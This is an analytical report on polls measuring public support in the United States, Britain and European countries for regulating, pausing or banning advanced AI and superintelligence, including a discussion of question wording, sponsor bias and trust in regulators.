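Germans and Spaniards are less worried than Americans about AI in general and about extinction. The French are less nervous about AI products than any English-speaking public that Ipsos surveyed, but they are almost as likely as Americans to see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

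## Support for pausing or regulating advanced AI

Polls on limiting AI often blur five policies: general regulation, an independent regulator, slowing down, a pause (a temporary halt to developing the most powerful AI systems), and a ban or treaty on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks). A person can support one and reject another, so it is hard to tell from these polls whether Americans are the keenest on strict limits, as one would expect if fear of extinction were mainly American. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports from a September 2026 poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

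### Rules and regulators

Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) found in *Preliminary survey results* that 92% of Europeans and 91% of Americans agreed that AI needs careful management. This statement is too mild to show much difference between publics.

In autumn 2025 YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether it was more important for governments to regulate AI effectively, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or for AI to be able to develop freely. Between 55% and 73% of people in each country chose effective regulation, while 11–20% chose free development. YouGov ran the survey on its own account to launch a monthly European poll. European leaders, by contrast, favoured investment over regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and since July 2026 the EU has postponed several of the obligations in its AI Act.

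Surveys have found majority support for regulating AI in both Britain and the United States, but they asked different questions, so the results can't show which public supports it more. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022. Agreeing with that statement is weaker than wanting the government to pass such laws. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the survey. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2025), the non-profit behind the March 2023 open letter, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, a wording that combines two policies.

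Two surveys asked about oversight bodies in the same words in Europe and the United States. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) uses a university-designed survey of 24,493 people in the United States, Britain, South Korea and eight continental European countries (Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland and Sweden). The paper dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another. Support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images, ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in Britain, with the United States in between.

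The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation ran the other survey, *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. In October 2023, it questioned between 1,090 and 1,164 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Support for a government-backed institute to test powerful AI ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. It was 62% in Britain, so American support was at most three points higher. Italy ranked highest here but joint lowest in Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey, so a country's rank depends heavily on which body the pollster describes. Results can also vary widely between surveys of the same country. NatCen reports that 58% of the British public thought an independent regulator should oversee AI, more than 20 points below Sacchi and Buzzelli's British figure.

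Two polls from January 2025 found much more support in Britain than in America for strengthening national AI safety institutes, but they asked about different proposals. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), a YouGov survey of 2,344 UK adults, 74% supported making Britain's AI Safety Institute a regulator. AIPI (2025) found that 56% of Americans favoured putting the US institute into law. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) explains that the British institute tested companies' models before release but couldn't compel changes, the power the proposal would have given it. The American institute wrote voluntary standards, and a new law would mainly have made it permanent. Among Americans, 12% opposed the idea and 32% were unsure, which seems to reflect unfamiliarity more than resistance.

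### Slowing down and pausing

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could escape human control. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then called for deliberately slowing development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In a poll that month, half of the American voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). In an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press, 64% of adults thought so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, whose president had rejected a slowdown (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

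Wanting AI development slowed down is a stronger position than thinking it is moving too fast, and most Americans already held it in 2023. PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for a pause, includes a YouGov poll in which 72% of Americans wanted AI to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. This preference is therefore at least as old as the open letters, and the warnings of 2026 can't have created it.

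Support looks lower in Britain than in the United States. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 57% of Britons supported slowing the increase in AI's capabilities and 24% opposed it. Much of the difference may come from the answer choices. Someone content with the current pace could oppose a slowdown in the British poll but would have had little reason to choose "speed up" in the American one.

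There seems to be no EU figure for public support for slowing AI as a policy in its own right. YouGov's seven-country question comes closest, but the people who chose regulation were accepting slower development as a trade-off and may not have wanted it for its own sake.

American polls on a pause date mostly from 2023, soon after the open letter, and their results depend on the wording. The Sentience Institute, a research non-profit, found 69% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov tried two framings and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities then rewrote the question to put less pressure on people to agree, and found 50% in favour and 25% against. These results suggest that, at the time, about half of Americans firmly supported a pause and another fifth supported it less firmly.

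In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. This proposal is stricter than a six-month pause because it has no end date. However, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. These people were probably expressing a general wish for caution, so their answers are weak evidence of support for a pause in particular.

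Politico's six-country poll of September 2026 asked about a pause, so it is the most promising source for comparing Americans with the French, Germans and Spaniards on this question. Loupia describes divisions over a pause and over competition. The extinction results can't substitute for the missing national figures on a pause, because a person can see a risk of extinction and still oppose a pause, for instance if they think China might not join it.

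### Bans and treaties on superintelligence

Two widely quoted British figures, 74% support for preventing superhuman AI and "over 60%" for a treaty, come from one YouGov poll conducted on 18–19 October 2023. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for binding limits on superintelligence, commissioned the poll two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. ControlAI gives the figure for the treaty as 60%, which PauseAI seems to have rounded up in its list of polls. The American results in the table also come from PauseAI's list, which credits the figure for a ban to the Sentience Institute and the other two to AIPI.

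| Proposal | Britain | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI from quickly becoming superhuman | 74% (2023), 73% (2025) | 70% | No figure |
| Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% (2025) | 63% | No figure |
| Sign a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI | 60% (2023) | 49% | No figure |

In the 2023 British poll, 74% thought public policy should stop AI from quickly acquiring superhuman abilities, but only 60% wanted to prevent this outright instead of delaying it. About one Briton in seven therefore seems to object to the speed of superintelligence's development more than to its existence, so the 74% figure probably overstates support for a ban.

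Americans and Britons are within four points of each other on the first two proposals, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of 1,000. The 11-point gap on a treaty is harder to explain by chance. AIPI's question used almost the same words as ControlAI's, and 20% of Americans opposed a treaty while 31% had no view. Americans may like treaties less. In Britain, though, hostility to international bodies doesn't seem to reduce support, since 69% of Leave voters in the EU referendum backed the treaty, compared with 60% of Remain voters.

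The strictest proposals are therefore at least as popular in Britain as in the United States. There seems to be no EU figure for either a ban or a treaty, so support there can't be compared. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, lists five on banning superintelligence and four on a treaty, each set from a single country. The database may have missed some polls, but the lack of EU figures is consistent with what pollsters have published elsewhere.

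Social Europe sums up Mandate's nine-country survey as a demand for "rules, not bans". But the survey was about AI in general, so it doesn't show whether people would support a ban on superintelligence. Someone who uses a chatbot every week would have good reason to oppose a ban on AI, but might still support one on superintelligence.

### Polls that campaign groups paid for

Campaign groups commissioned most of these results and chose the wording, so a critic could say that they designed the polls to get the answers they wanted. ControlAI's 2023 poll gives this criticism some support, because a majority backed every regulation it proposed. When YouGov asked whether companies should have to register large training runs (the computing jobs that produce a new model), 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. ControlAI considered this strong support for such a technical question. But many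 Britons said they understood little about AI, so a good number probably agreed because the proposal sounded responsible, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence.

Comparing polls from different sponsors helps to show how much wording matters. ControlAI found that 87% of Britons would support a law making developers prove their systems safe before release. In the British government's survey, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Similarly, 74% in ControlAI's polling said the AI Safety Institute should become a regulator, while 62% in the government's survey supported an institute that only evaluated AI. People would normally find the weaker proposals easier to accept, so the campaign group's wording may have added ten points or more. However, the surveys were conducted at different times, and the government was not neutral either, since it was about to host a summit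 on the subject.

Poll results don't always support the sponsor's position. AIPI campaigns for regulation, but its poll found that fewer than half of Americans favoured a treaty. Rethink Priorities has ties to the movement most worried about extinction, but it found the lowest support for a pause.

Questions that force a choice guard against acquiescence better than a neutral sponsor does, because respondents can't agree with everything. YouGov's question to the seven EU countries forced a choice, as did parts of Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*. *UK AI Compass* asked Britons to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies, and found that they overwhelmingly wanted more active regulation. The project also tested five policy messages on its respondents, as sponsors often do to find out which arguments work.

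Support for general regulation remains strong under these checks. Support for a pause falls to about half when the wording is more balanced, and there is no independent check on the figures for a ban or treaty. Differences between polls also distort the comparison between countries. British figures come largely from a campaign group's yes-or-no questions, while the main EU figures come from a pollster's forced choice, so Britons may appear to favour stricter rules than continental Europeans mainly because the polls differed.

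### Whether extinction is the motive

Even sincere support for regulation may have little to do with extinction. Sacchi and Buzzelli tested another possible reason, concern about jobs, by describing different effects of AI on employment and asking respondents how strictly governments should regulate AI at work. Demand for strict rules was highest in scenarios where AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms any extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the scenario affected answers across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right.

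The experiment shows that jobs affect support for regulation, but not that they matter more than extinction. People are evidently weighing gains against losses, which suggests they don't think AI is about to kill everyone. But the experiment was about AI in the workplace, where jobs are the obvious concern, and none of the scenarios varied the risk of losing control. A direct test would tell one group about a safe AI that destroys jobs and another about a dangerous AI that creates them, then compare how much regulation each group wanted.

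The British government's survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the Center for AI Safety's statement. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% in any country disagreed. Support for independent testing was higher, ranging from 59% to 76%. In Britain, at least 20% of respondents must have wanted testing without agreeing with the statement. Concern about extinction therefore can't explain all the support for testing, though it could explain much of it.

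When polls cover several policies or worries at once, respondents mostly focus on everyday harms. The most popular measure in ControlAI's 2023 poll was a ban on deepfakes, supported by 86%, compared with 60% for a treaty on superintelligence. In NatCen's survey about uses such as facial recognition and welfare assessments, 65% of respondents said that a right to appeal an AI's decision to a human would make them more comfortable. AI Impacts' review of early polls found that Americans also worry more about everyday harms. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll still found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

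In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. When asked separately about protecting workers, about as many said the same. "Human control" is a broad phrase that could mean stopping a superintelligence from taking over or making sure that a person, not a program, decides who gets a loan.

### Trust in the regulators

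People also need to trust regulators to do their job. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) records how many people in each country surveyed had some or a lot of trust in their own country, the EU and the United States to regulate AI effectively.

| Public surveyed, 2025 | Own country | The EU | The United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Britain | 57% | 56% | 37% |
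| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 35% |
| Spain | 55% | 61% | 34% |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% |

Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country, and fewer distrusted the EU (40%) than the United States (47%). Poushter and colleagues found that 36% of Democrats trusted the United States on AI, compared with 54% of Republicans. Democrats were later the most likely to say that AI was moving too fast. Low trust in their government may be why many Americans look elsewhere for oversight. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, and the Future of Life Institute's respondents put international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide how advanced AI develops.

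In most countries, people who were mainly concerned about AI trusted regulators less than people who were mainly excited did. In Greece, 30% of concerned people trusted the EU on AI, compared with 62% of excited people. Poll respondents who oppose a new regulator could therefore include worried people who expect it to fail, as well as people who think AI needs no regulator.

Low trust in their country to regulate AI may help explain why Italians were among the least supportive of an independent authority in Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey. In Pew's survey, Italians were as worried about AI as Americans, but only 37% trusted their own country to regulate it. Trust is clearly not the whole explanation, because South Koreans trusted their country almost as much as Britons did (55% compared with 57%) but were about 20 points less likely to want the authority.
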